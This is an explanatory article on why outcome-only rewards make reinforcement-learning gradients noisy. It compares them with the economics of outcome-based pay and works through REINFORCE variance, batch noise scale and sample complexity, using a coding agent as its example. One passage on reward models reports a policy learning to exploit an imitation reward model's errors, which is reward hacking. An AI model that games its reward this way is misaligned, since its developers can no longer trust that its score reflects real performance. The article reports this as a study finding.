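# What outcome-only rewards cost a learning system: gradient variance and credit assignment

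## Outcome pay for workers and outcome rewards for learning systems

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries a task, a scoring rule turns what happened into numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the kinds of action that earned high rewards become more likely. The people who set up the training can score the steps as the system takes them, or they can score only the result once the task is over. A reward based only on the result is called an outcome-only reward.

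Employers face a similar choice. They can pay for results, as with a salesperson's commission or a sharecropper's share of the harvest, or they can pay for inputs such as hours, effort or adherence to a procedure. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and a standard argument for paying for inputs is that results depend partly on luck. Most workers dislike an income that depends on luck, so an employer who pays for results must pay them extra to accept the risk.

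Luck affects the scores of learning systems too, but this alone doesn't show that developers should reward the steps. The argument for doing so with workers depends on a particular fact about them that may not be true of learning systems.

### A program that must pass its tests

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the large language model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model receives the files of a real software project and a request for a specific change. It works as a coding agent, in a loop. The model writes a command to read a file, edit it or run a program, an isolated computer executes the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. A set of tests runs on the resulting files only after the attempt ends. Some of the tests, which the model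 never sees, check the new behaviour, and others check that the old features still work.

The reward is the fraction of new-behaviour checks that the program passes, or zero if it breaks any existing feature. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores zero.

Most basic reinforcement learning terms apply to this example. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, and the situation is all the model's commands and their outputs so far in the attempt. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode. On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks are to add original features to existing projects, the median attempt took 150 steps before training and 98 after.

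The *return* is the total reward in an episode, or the total from a given step onward. With an outcome-only reward, every reward before the end is zero, so the return from every step is the final score. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, also allows later rewards to count for less, by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting encourages faster solutions, but it doesn't affect the comparison with wages, and for a task of known length one can set the factor to 1.

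What counts as a step is partly a matter of choice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes two levels. Treating each turn of the loop as a single action gives horizons of roughly 10 to 100 or more. If every token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action, even one long answer to a competition mathematics problem has a horizon in the tens of thousands.

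With *rewards along the way*, a developer might give the coding agent a small reward for reproducing a bug before trying to fix it, or have a second model grade each command. The reward that Mehta and colleagues used is more finely graded than pass or fail, but it is still outcome-only, because the checks run once, on the finished files, and produce one number. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the simplest outcome-only reward, which is 1 if the submitted change passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

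Outcome-only rewards are attractive because the developer needs only to recognise a good result, not to know how to do the task. They also work. After training, Mehta and colleagues' model solved 43.4 percent of the DeepSWE tasks at the first attempt, up from 31.0 percent. A system can therefore learn from a single number at the end of a task, but how efficiently it does so remains an open question.

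### Which steps deserve the credit

Suppose a 150-step episode ends with a score of zero. The agent may have misread the request at step 3 and done everything after that competently, or it may have done well until step 140 and then deleted a file that another feature needed. The score is the same in both cases. *Credit assignment* means finding out which actions in an episode caused its result.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. His example was a game of chess in which a machine might make a million internal decisions before winning or losing. He thought that giving each decision a millionth of the credit could work if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, but that machines whose decisions were that independent were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

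In the late 1950s, Richard Friedberg built a distant ancestor of the coding agent, a system that learned to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program succeeded, the system made the individual instructions in that program more likely to appear again. It eventually solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than would be expected from pure chance. Minsky attributed this partly to credit assignment, since the system rewarded instructions individually even though an instruction is useful only in combination with others.

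The simplest training methods for language models still spread credit evenly across the actions in an episode. Zhang describes how, in long agent episodes, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. In one reported software-engineering setup, the average episode had about 64 turns, so a bad score may penalise mostly good actions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* that outcome-only training signals success but gives little direct guidance about the decisions in between. Over many episodes the errors tend to average out, because good actions appear in successful attempts more often than bad ones do. How much data this takes depends on the gradient variance, which measures how much the gradient estimates differ from one batch of episodes to the next.

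An employer who sees only the final result has a similar problem, because a bad quarter may reflect a lazy salesperson or a bad market. Economists have described precisely what the employer loses by not knowing which.

### The wage contract of Holmström and Milgrom

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the model in 1987. Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Oliver Hart, and the prize committee's scientific background paper, *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), gives a compact version of the model.

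A worker chooses a level of effort, a. Effort has a cost to the worker, c(a), which rises faster and faster as effort increases. The result that the employer receives is

x = θa + ε

where θ is the worker's productivity (how much each unit of effort adds to the result) and ε is luck, a random term that averages zero and has variance Var(ε). The employer observes x but not a, and so cannot tell effort from luck. Pay, t, is a fixed sum f plus a share k of the result:

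t = f + kx

With k = 0 the worker is on a plain salary, and with k = 1 every extra unit of result goes to the worker. The worker's utility is expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a penalty for uncertainty:

U = E(t) − c(a) − ½ r Var(t)

Here E(t) is average pay, Var(t) is the variance of pay, and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. Holmström (2016) calls r the charge for risk bearing in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The term ½ r Var(t) is the *risk premium*, the extra average pay that makes uncertain pay as attractive to this worker as certain pay. Employers are often richer than their workers or have their money spread over more ventures, so the model treats them as risk-neutral. They have no risk premium because they care only about the average.

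In a simple model where the worker acts only once, elaborate schemes such as a bonus for reaching a target do better than pay that rises in a straight line with results. Real workers, however, act many times before anyone measures the result. Holmström points out that a salesperson who has already met the monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, will push sales into next month. A linear contract removes this incentive because it pays the same for every sale. In the 1987 model, the worker makes a long series of choices, and the best contract pays in proportion to total sales, regardless of when they occurred. Such pay is close to an outcome-only reward for a long episode, and it works well for the worker.

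To find the best share, begin with the worker. Under share k, an extra unit of effort adds kθ to expected pay, and the worker stops where this equals the marginal cost of effort:

c′(a) = kθ

The fixed sum f drops out of this choice, and so does luck, because the worker's effort does not change its variance. Now add the worker's utility to the employer's expected profit. Pay cancels, since one side's expense is the other's income, and what remains is the total surplus:

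S = θa − c(a) − ½ r k² Var(ε)

The employer should choose k to make S as large as possible and then use f to divide it. Raising k slightly increases effort by θ/c″ per unit of k, where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Each unit of that extra effort is worth θ − c′(a), or θ(1 − k). Against this, raising k adds r k Var(ε) to the risk premium. The best share is the one at which gain and loss balance:

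k = 1 / (1 + r c″ Var(ε) / θ²)

The worker's share k is smaller when luck plays a larger part (a large Var(ε)), when the worker is more averse to risk (a large r), or when effort responds weakly to incentives (a large c″), and it is larger when effort is more productive. As r or Var(ε) approaches zero, k approaches 1. As either grows without limit, k approaches 0 and the contract becomes a plain salary. Evidence on whether real contracts follow this pattern is mixed, but the model's logic is clear enough to use.

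### One case in numbers

Let θ = 1, let the cost of effort be a²/2 (so c″ = 1), let luck have variance 1, and let r = 2. The worker's share is then k = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The worker sets effort equal to the share, so effort is also 1/3. The average result is 1/3, the effort costs 1/18 and the risk premium is 1/9, which leaves a surplus of 1/6.

The alternatives are as follows.

| Contract | Effort | Average result | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
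|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain salary, effort unseen (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best share (k = 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Full outcome pay (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Salary conditional on observed effort | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Full outcome pay, risk-neutral worker (r = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Full outcome pay gets the most work out of the worker but is the worst contract in the table. The worker puts in the efficient amount of effort, which is worth 1/2 after its cost, but also bears all the risk, at a cost of 1. The net result is a loss of 1/2, so the two parties would do better with no contract. In this example, the same is true whenever the worker's share of the outcome is above 2/3.

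The worker bears the risk at first but can refuse the job, so the employer has to offer at least as much utility as the worker could get elsewhere. This condition is called the participation constraint, and it is why Holmström concludes that the employer ultimately bears the burden of extra risk. If the worker's alternative is worth zero, average pay under the best share must be 1/6, of which 1/18 compensates for effort and 1/9, or two thirds of the wage bill, compensates for risk. Under full outcome pay, the employer would have to hand over the entire result plus a fixed 1/2.

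If the employer can observe effort, all of this expense disappears. The employer can pay a salary of 1/2 for an effort of 1 and nothing for less. The worker's pay no longer depends on luck, the employer absorbs the good and bad years at no cost, and the surplus rises from 1/6 to 1/2. A way of observing effort is therefore worth up to 1/3 in this example. A third of that gain (1/9) is the saved risk premium. The other 2/9 comes from additional work, because an employer who pays on outcomes has to keep incentives weak to limit the risk premium, and weak incentives produce little effort.

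This is the risk-sharing argument for paying for inputs. Holmström's informativeness principle extends it to imperfect signals of effort. The employer in the model cares only about results, not about fairness or effort for its own sake, and pays for effort because effort is less noisy than results.

### A worker who does not mind risk

The last row of the table has the same surplus as the row above it, even though the employer observes only the result. With r = 0, the worker is indifferent to the variance of pay, so the formula gives k = 1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this arrangement a franchise contract. The worker pays the employer a fixed fee (1/2 in the example, if the employer takes the whole surplus) and keeps whatever the work brings in. The worker therefore receives all the benefit of extra effort and bears all its cost, and so chooses the efficient amount of work.

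In practice, the worker must be able to afford the fee. If luck follows a normal distribution, the worker in the example will take in less than the fee about 31 percent of the time, so someone without savings cannot sign such a contract even if they are indifferent to risk. A risk-neutral worker with enough money should bear the whole outcome, and a device for observing effort is then worth nothing. More generally, with the other numbers as above, observing effort is worth r/(2(1 + r)), which falls steadily to zero as the worker's risk aversion, r, does. The risk-sharing argument for input pay therefore depends entirely on risk aversion.

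In the standard formulation, a learning system has r = 0. Murphy defines the goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with no variance term. For example, one policy for the coding task might pass exactly half of the checks on every attempt, while another passes all of them on half of its attempts and none on the rest. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so the training objective ranks them as equal. A worker with r = 2, paid the same amounts, would value the steady record at 0.5 and the erratic one at 0.25.

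A trained system may still behave cautiously because of what the reward measures. Under the rule that wipes out the score when an old feature breaks, reckless edits lower the *average* score, so the policy has good reason to avoid them. The standard objective doesn't include a penalty for variance, but a developer could subtract one by hand, which would amount to choosing a positive r.

The participation constraint is also missing. A developer doesn't have to offer a policy an expected return as good as it could get elsewhere before training it, and a larger reward costs the developer no money because the reward is a number in a computation. If a developer did train a system with r above zero, its policy would tend to avoid risky actions, but the developer would not owe it a risk premium.

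Noisy outcomes can waste a learning system's computing time even when no one dislikes risk, although the economists' reasoning seems to imply that such a system should receive the purest form of outcome pay, with k = 1 and no attention to the steps. The method of Mehta and colleagues runs eight attempts at each task and learns only from the differences between their scores. If the reward were pass or fail, and each attempt had a 10 percent chance of passing, all eight attempts would receive the same score 43 percent of the time. The training algorithm would then learn nothing from them, though they would still have used computing time. At a 5 percent chance of passing, the figure is 66 percent. Partial credit reduces this waste, which is one reason for using it.

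The wage model leaves out this problem because its worker knows from the start how productive effort is, how burdensome it is and how luck is distributed. The worker can therefore work out the best effort in advance, and later bad luck is unpleasant but not confusing. That is why a single payment on total sales, made after a long series of choices, does not harm the quality of those choices. A policy at the start of training lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the final scores, so noisy outcomes still hinder it even when r = 0 and the risk term vanishes.

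## How a reward at the end makes the learning signal noisy

A neural-network policy has parameters, numbers that training adjusts. The policy gradient gives the rate at which the expected return rises as each parameter increases. Training adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that increases the expected return, runs the changed policy and repeats. The expected return is an average over every possible episode, and 100 yes-or-no choices already allow about 10³⁰ episodes. The algorithm therefore has to estimate the gradient from a sample of episodes, which exposes training to luck that the exact gradient would avoid.

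### The REINFORCE estimator

The standard estimate, REINFORCE, comes from Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows that the algorithms developers now use on language models have the same general form as REINFORCE.

Write P(τ) for the probability of an episode τ under the current policy and R(τ) for its return. The expected return, summed over all possible episodes, is

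J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

A change in the parameters changes how likely each episode is, but not what a given episode earns. With ∇ standing for the list of slopes,

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ)

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the sum does not weight episodes by their probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ), which turns the sum into an average:

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

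The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms drop out, since they do not contain the policy's parameters. What remains is an estimate that needs only one finished episode:

ĝ = R × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, in situation s_t. Each ∇log π term, which Williams calls an *eligibility*, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

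The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many episodes is the true gradient. Williams proved this for the case of a single reward at the end of an episode. The algorithm needs no model of the environment and very little memory. It adds up the eligibilities while the policy acts, then multiplies the sum by the reward at the end of the episode.

That multiplication adds noise because every action's eligibility is multiplied by the same R, which depends on chance at all H steps. Williams reported that the episodic version was especially slow in simulations, and thought this unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. The sum of eligibilities tends to move further from zero with each extra token, like a random walk, and the whole sum is then multiplied by one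 noisy outcome.

There is a partial remedy when rewards arrive along the way. In any situation, the eligibilities average zero over the policy's own actions, because the probabilities of those actions always add up to 1:

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying an eligibility by a number fixed before the action therefore adds noise to the estimate without changing its average. Rewards from before step t are such numbers, so the algorithm can leave them out and multiply the eligibility at step t by only the rewards from step t onward. *Variance Reduction for Policy-Gradient Methods via Empirical Variance Minimization* (Kaledin, Golubev and Belomestny, 2022) uses this form of the estimator.

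With an outcome-only reward, leaving out earlier rewards changes nothing because there are none. The algorithm receives the effect of luck in the earlier steps only as part of the final score.

### One choice among a hundred

Consider a task of H = 100 independent yes-or-no choices, scored by the number right. Each choice has its own parameter, w, and the logistic function turns w into the probability of choosing correctly:

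p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The policy starts at w = 0, where this probability, p, is 1/2. For a logistic choice the eligibility is y − p, where y is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, so at the start it is +1/2 after a right choice and −1/2 after a wrong one. The true gradient for one choice is the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at the start.

Suppose first that each choice earns its own reward of 1 or 0. The estimate for a choice is 1/2 when the choice is right and 0 when it is wrong. These values average 1/4, which is the correct value, and their variance is 1/16.

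Now suppose that the algorithm sees only the total. If a choice is right, the total averages 50.5, so the estimate averages +25.25. If the choice is wrong, the total averages 49.5 and the estimate −24.75. The average of the two is again 1/4, but the signal is now a small difference between two large numbers. To get the variance, note that the squared eligibility is always 1/4, so the squared estimate is R²/4. The average of R² is its variance plus its squared mean, H/4 + H²/4. Hence

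Var(ĝ) = (H² + H)/16 − 1/16 = (H² + H − 1)/16

which is about 631 at H = 100. The standard deviation is about 25, a hundred times the gradient itself.

Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. A reasonable target is a standard error of 1/8, half the gradient. Reaching it takes 4 episodes with a reward for each choice, but about 40,400 with only the total reward. Even with that many, the estimated slope has the wrong sign about 2 percent of the time. The same 40,400 episodes are enough to estimate the slopes for all 100 parameters.

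Most of the variance of 631 comes from the size of the score. Subtracting the expected score of 50 (a baseline) before the update would reduce the variance to about 6. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the other 99 choices.

The example also shows how much dropping past rewards reduces the variance. If each point arrived as soon as the policy made the choice, the estimate for the last choice would involve only its own point and have a variance of 1/16. The estimate for the first choice would still have a variance of 631, but the average over all 100 would be about 215, roughly a third of that. This reduction doesn't require information about which choice earned which point, but it disappears when the same points arrive as one total at the end.

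The example is harsher than most real training because each choice has its own parameter, while a neural network uses the same parameters at many steps. If one parameter governed all 100 choices, its true gradient would be 25 and the variance of its estimate about 63,700. The variance is larger than with separate parameters, but the gradient is also larger, so about 410 episodes would be enough. The number of episodes needed depends on the variance divided by the squared size of the gradient, which *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) calls the noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is H² + H − 1, or 10,099, with separate parameters and about 102 with a shared one.

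How fast the ratio grows with the horizon therefore depends on how the gradient changes. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove that for an outcome reward between 0 and 1, the ratio grows at most in proportion to H if the gradient does not shrink as H grows. The example of the hundred choices shows why this condition is needed. Dividing the score by H puts it between 0 and 1. With a shared parameter, the gradient is then 1/4 at any horizon, and the ratio grows roughly as H. With separate parameters, each slope is 1/(4H), and the ratio grows as H². If rewards accumulate, so that the total can grow with the horizon, the standard bounds grow as H³.

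Wei and colleagues also measured the ratio on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, over 5, 25 and 200 steps, scoring the policy only at the end. The ratio rose with the horizon and was higher for the robot than for the pendulum. The gradient in these tasks also grew with the horizon, rather than shrinking as it does in the worst case.

Luck after an action also matters in less artificial tasks. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) splits the noise in one action's update into three parts, which come from the situation the policy reaches, its random choice of action there, and everything that follows. The paper cites measurements on simulated robots in which the noise from later events was about as large as the noise from the choice of action, and both were several orders of magnitude larger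 than the noise from the situation.

### When every choice has to be right

The number right is a generous score, since each good choice adds a point whatever the others do. Many tasks are less forgiving. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 if all H choices are right and 0 otherwise, and that the policy gets each one right with probability p. An episode then succeeds with probability p^H. A failed episode gives an estimate of exactly zero, because the algorithm multiplies every eligibility by a reward of zero. In a successful episode every choice was right, so each eligibility is 1 − p. The mean and variance for one choice are

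E(ĝ) = (1 − p) p^H

Var(ĝ) = (1 − p)² p^H (1 − p^H)

Dividing the variance by the squared mean leaves (1 − p^H)/p^H. To bring the standard error down to half the gradient, the algorithm needs four times that many episodes:

n = 4(1 − p^H) / p^H

For H = 100 this gives the following.

| Chance that each choice is right | Chance that the episode succeeds | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | 7 |
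| 0.95 | 0.6 percent | 670 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 percent | 150,600 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

At p = 0.9, about four of the 150,600 episodes succeed, and all the learning comes from those four. With a reward for each choice, a single episode would be enough at the same p.

The absolute variance in this version is about 0.0000003 at p = 0.9, compared with 631 for the total score. The task is still harder to learn because the gradient is even smaller. Cheng and colleagues note that the variance of the policy gradient estimate can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, and here the noise-to-signal ratio grows exponentially.

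*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses a more general version of this model to study how the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the horizon. A solution consists of reasoning points, each with prerequisites, and the policy gets each point right independently with probability p. The policy reaches the goal only if it gets the goal's whole chain of prerequisites right, so its probability of success is p raised to the length of that chain. A 100-step episode in which only ten steps are essential succeeds with probability p¹⁰, or 35 percent at p = 0.9.

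The all-or-nothing model also often overstates how hard real tasks are, because it treats every error as final. A coding agent that makes a mistake at step 40 can notice a failing test at step 60 and fix the mistake.

The table shows why the starting policy matters so much. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 is a modest improvement at each step, but it cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of more than 20,000. For a pass-or-fail reward, the horizon affects the formula only through the chance of success. Before its training, Mehta and colleagues' coding model had an average first-attempt success rate of 31 percent. A task with that success rate needs about nine episodes by this measure, however many steps it has. Outcome-only training on long tasks is therefore practical for a policy that already succeeds occasionally, but close to hopeless for one that starts from random behaviour. Other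 algorithms may need fewer episodes than plain REINFORCE, within lower bounds that apply to any algorithm.

### From noise to training time

A noisy estimate is still right on average, so an algorithm could take many small steps and let the errors cancel. In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) worked out how many steps this takes. Their result covers stochastic gradient descent, the general method of minimising a function f by following noisy estimates of its gradient. In reinforcement learning, f can be the expected return with its sign reversed.

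They assume that the estimates are unbiased with variance at most σ², and that the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the parameters move. After N steps, with a suitable step size, the parameters at a randomly chosen step satisfy

E‖∇f‖² / L ≤ L D²/N + 2Dσ/√N

where D² = 2(f_start − f_best)/L measures how much room for improvement there was at the beginning. The left-hand side shrinks as the parameters approach a point where no small change helps.

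The first term on the right would remain even without noise, and doubling the number of steps halves it. The second term is due to the noise, and halving it takes four times as many steps. Once the second term dominates, the number of steps needed to reach a given precision is proportional to σ². In the hundred-choice example, replacing separate rewards with a total raises the variance 10,099-fold while leaving the gradient unchanged, so when the second term dominates, the guarantee requires about ten thousand times as many steps. More steps are needed because a noisier estimate requires smaller ones. The step size must be no larger than a quantity proportional to 1/(σ√N).

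The bound treats σ² as a constant, which is a simplification for policy gradients. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* studies how the noise varies with the policy's parameters and over the course of training. In the all-or-nothing version of the hundred-choice task, the noise-to-signal ratio falls from about 37,600 at p = 0.9 to 1.7 at p = 0.99, so learning speeds up as the policy improves. But learning gets harder in the version scored by the number right, with no baseline, where the ratio rises from 10,099 at p = 0.5 to about 88,500 at p = 0.9 because the scores get larger while the gradient shrinks.

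Rare actions also make the noise uneven. In the logistic example, an action that the policy takes with probability 0.01 has an eligibility of 0.99, while the usual action has an eligibility of magnitude 0.01. *From Outcomes to Actions* identifies rare actions as one cause of instability in training language agents, since they can make individual gradient estimates disproportionately large. *The Optimal Token Baseline* links high variance to training collapse following a surge in the size of the gradient.

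Reducing the variance does not always speed up learning as much as theory suggests. Kaledin and colleagues reduced it by up to a thousandfold on standard test problems, but learning improved little in some environments. Gradient noise is one of several factors that limit learning, so reducing it helps most where it is the main one.

### How far larger batches help

Since averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, a developer with enough computers can run many episodes at once and average the results before each update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give a formula for how far this works. Let G be the true gradient and tr(Σ) the sum of the variances of all its components when the estimate uses a single example. The *gradient noise scale* is

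B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

If one episode counts as one example, this is the noise-to-signal ratio again. McCandlish and colleagues show that, with the best step size, an update from a batch of B examples makes the fraction

1 / (1 + B_noise/B)

of the progress that the exact gradient would make. The simple form of the noise scale assumes that the objective curves equally in all directions, which is unrealistic, but they found that it usually differs from the exact form only by a small constant factor.

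With a separate reward for each of the hundred choices, the noise scale is 1, and a batch of 8 episodes gives 89 percent of the possible progress. With only the total reward, the noise scale is 10,099. A batch of 8 then gives 0.08 percent, a batch of about 10,100 gives half, and a batch of 100,000 gives 91 percent.

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it roughly doubles the progress per update, so training needs about half as many updates and the same total number of episodes. This saves time because computers can run the episodes in parallel. When the batch is much larger than the noise scale, the estimate is already close to the true gradient, and extra episodes add little. When the batch size equals the noise scale, training takes about twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of episodes.

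McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction by training systems at many batch sizes on tasks from image recognition to video games. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations (not episodes) for the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within an order of magnitude. The useful batch typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a training run, as the gradient shrank and the noise did not.

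McCandlish and colleagues also expected sparse rewards and long horizons to raise the noise scale. Their game results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of either factor. The five-a-side version of Dota had a higher noise scale than the one-against-one version, but the two differ in many ways, and they suspected that the greater variety of situations caused the difference. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of horizon length, because they changed the number of steps within the same task.

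### When every attempt earns the same

Low variance doesn't help if the gradient is also small. Ghadimi and Lan's guarantee is about reaching a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and a policy can be at such a point while failing almost every time. In the all-or-nothing task with p = 0.5, the slope for each choice is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, so even following the exact gradient would barely change the policy.

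The cause is a lack of spread in the rewards. Because eligibilities average zero, subtracting the expected reward V from the reward r leaves the true gradient unchanged:

∇V = E[(r − V) ∇log P]

If nearly all the answers the policy is likely to give earn about the same reward, whether high or low, r − V is close to zero for all of them, and so is the gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that, for language models, the size of the gradient for a given prompt is at most proportional to the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. Reducing the standard deviation a thousandfold therefore lowers this bound a hundredfold.

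They then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no spread in reward and a low average reward. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning. It was only 0.05 under supervised training, which shows the model correct answers.

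To test whether these results were due to noise from sampling too few answers to find the good ones, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to favour certain labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some of the examples. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly succeeded. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/s² for reinforcement learning, where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, but only as log(1/s) for supervised training.

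A short period of supervised training solved the problem, while larger steps and added randomness in the policy did not. On NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 with supervised training first. Supervised training with 1 percent of the labelled examples and 40 percent of the usual steps led to 96 percent of the reward achieved with the full supervised phase. A few demonstrations moved the policy off the plateau, much as raising p does in the all-or-nothing task.

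Some variance in the reward is useful, because outcome-only training works by comparing what a policy earns when it varies its actions. In the wage model, by contrast, all the variance is luck. When the hundred choices start at p = 0.5, the variance of the total score is 25, and each choice contributes 1/4. For any one choice, its own 1/4 carries the information, and the 24.75 from the other 99 choices is noise. A test that passes or fails at random adds noise for every choice without adding information about any of them.

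Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't help either, since it increases the gradient and the standard deviation of its estimate by the same factor. The spread in rewards has to come from distinguishing between answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with several *reward models*, which are learned functions that score its answers. One existing reward model served as the true reward. Five others, trained to imitate it, ranked pairs of Pythia's answers correctly only 59 to 66 percent of the time. The researchers also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores. After they put all the reward models on a common scale, the variance of this model's scores was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imitations.

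When the policy was trained with the perfectly accurate reward model, its true reward rose significantly more slowly than with the less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the inaccurate models worked better than training on the true reward.

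That advantage did not last with longer training. When the policy trained on an imitation, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, because the policy learned to exploit the imitation's errors. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the greatest spread produced the largest increase in its own scores for every policy tested. The true reward did not rise to match, because that model was inaccurate.

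## How many more episodes outcome-only learning needs

REINFORCE needs about 40,400 episodes to estimate the slopes of the hundred-choice task from total scores, but other algorithms can do much better with the same scores. Code a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and let x_h be the policy's answer to question h and w_h the right answer. Then

score = 50 + ½ (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₁₀₀w₁₀₀)

The algorithm has access to its own answers, so each episode gives it one linear equation in the 100 unknown values of w. About 100 episodes of random answers give enough equations to solve for all the values exactly. With a reward for each choice, one episode is enough, because even a reward of zero reveals the right answer. With only the total reward, this algorithm therefore needs about 100 times as many episodes, whereas REINFORCE needed about 10,000 times as many.

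The trick relies on exact scores and a formula that the algorithm knows in advance. Theorists have worked out how many more episodes outcome-only learning needs under weaker assumptions and, in some cases, the minimum that any algorithm would need.

### Sample complexity and coverage

The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can, with high probability, produce a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Researchers prove an upper bound by exhibiting an algorithm that needs no more episodes than the bound, and a lower bound by constructing a family of tasks on which every algorithm needs at least that many. Most of the bounds below are some quantity divided by ε², because halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of episodes grows but can't be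 used to predict it for a particular task.

The number of episodes needed also depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data represent the behaviour that the algorithm has to judge. Suppose that coin flips produced the data for the hundred-choice task. The best policy always answers each question correctly, and the data contain the right answer half the time, so the ratio for each step is 2. For whole episodes the ratio is about 10³⁰, because the best policy always produces the one perfect episode and coin flips almost never do. The data therefore cover individual steps well but whole episodes very poorly. C stands for the largest step-level ratio across all situations and actions, which is called state-action concentrability.

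When an episode's outcome is a sum of contributions from its steps, learning from outcome labels does not require coverage of whole episodes, even though each label applies to a whole episode. Requiring that coverage would make learning impractical for any long task.

### Recovering the step rewards from the totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, extended the linear-equation idea to tasks in which actions change the situation. They assume S possible situations, A possible actions and a total that is the sum of the step rewards. Their algorithm counts how often each combination of situation and action occurred in each episode, and estimates a reward for each combination by least squares. To make itself try actions with little data, it adds random noise to the estimates, with more noise where there is less data. It then plans as if the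 noisy rewards were the true ones.

They measure performance by regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best policy over K episodes. When the algorithm must also learn how the environment works, its regret grows in proportion to

S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K

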